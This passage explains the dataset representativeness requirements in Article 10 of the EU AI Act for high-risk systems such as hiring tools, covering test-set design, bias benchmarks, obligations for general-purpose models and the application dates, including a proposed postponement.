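The data used to train, validate and test such a system must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for its intended purpose. The Act gives no formula or numerical threshold for this, but it requires the data to have suitable statistical properties, including, where applicable, with regard to the people on whom the provider intends to use the system. The data must also take account of the place and setting of use as far as the purpose requires. A provider can meet the statistical requirements by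 combining several datasets.

The relevant population for a hiring system is therefore closer to its expected applicants than to a country's residents. The wording also seems to leave room for oversampling. A provider could use one test set that matches the proportions of groups among applicants and another with extra cases from small groups, and explain what each is for. A low B_rep against national statistics would be neither necessary nor sufficient to comply.

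Article 10 doesn't regulate public bias benchmarks themselves, but it applies when the provider of a high-risk system uses one as testing data. Providers of general-purpose language models have separate obligations under the Act, although a provider who builds such a model into a high-risk hiring system has to consider Article 10 for that system.

Under the original Act, Article 10 applies from 2 August 2026 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 for systems in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The deadline depends on the progress of that amendment, so providers should take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act.
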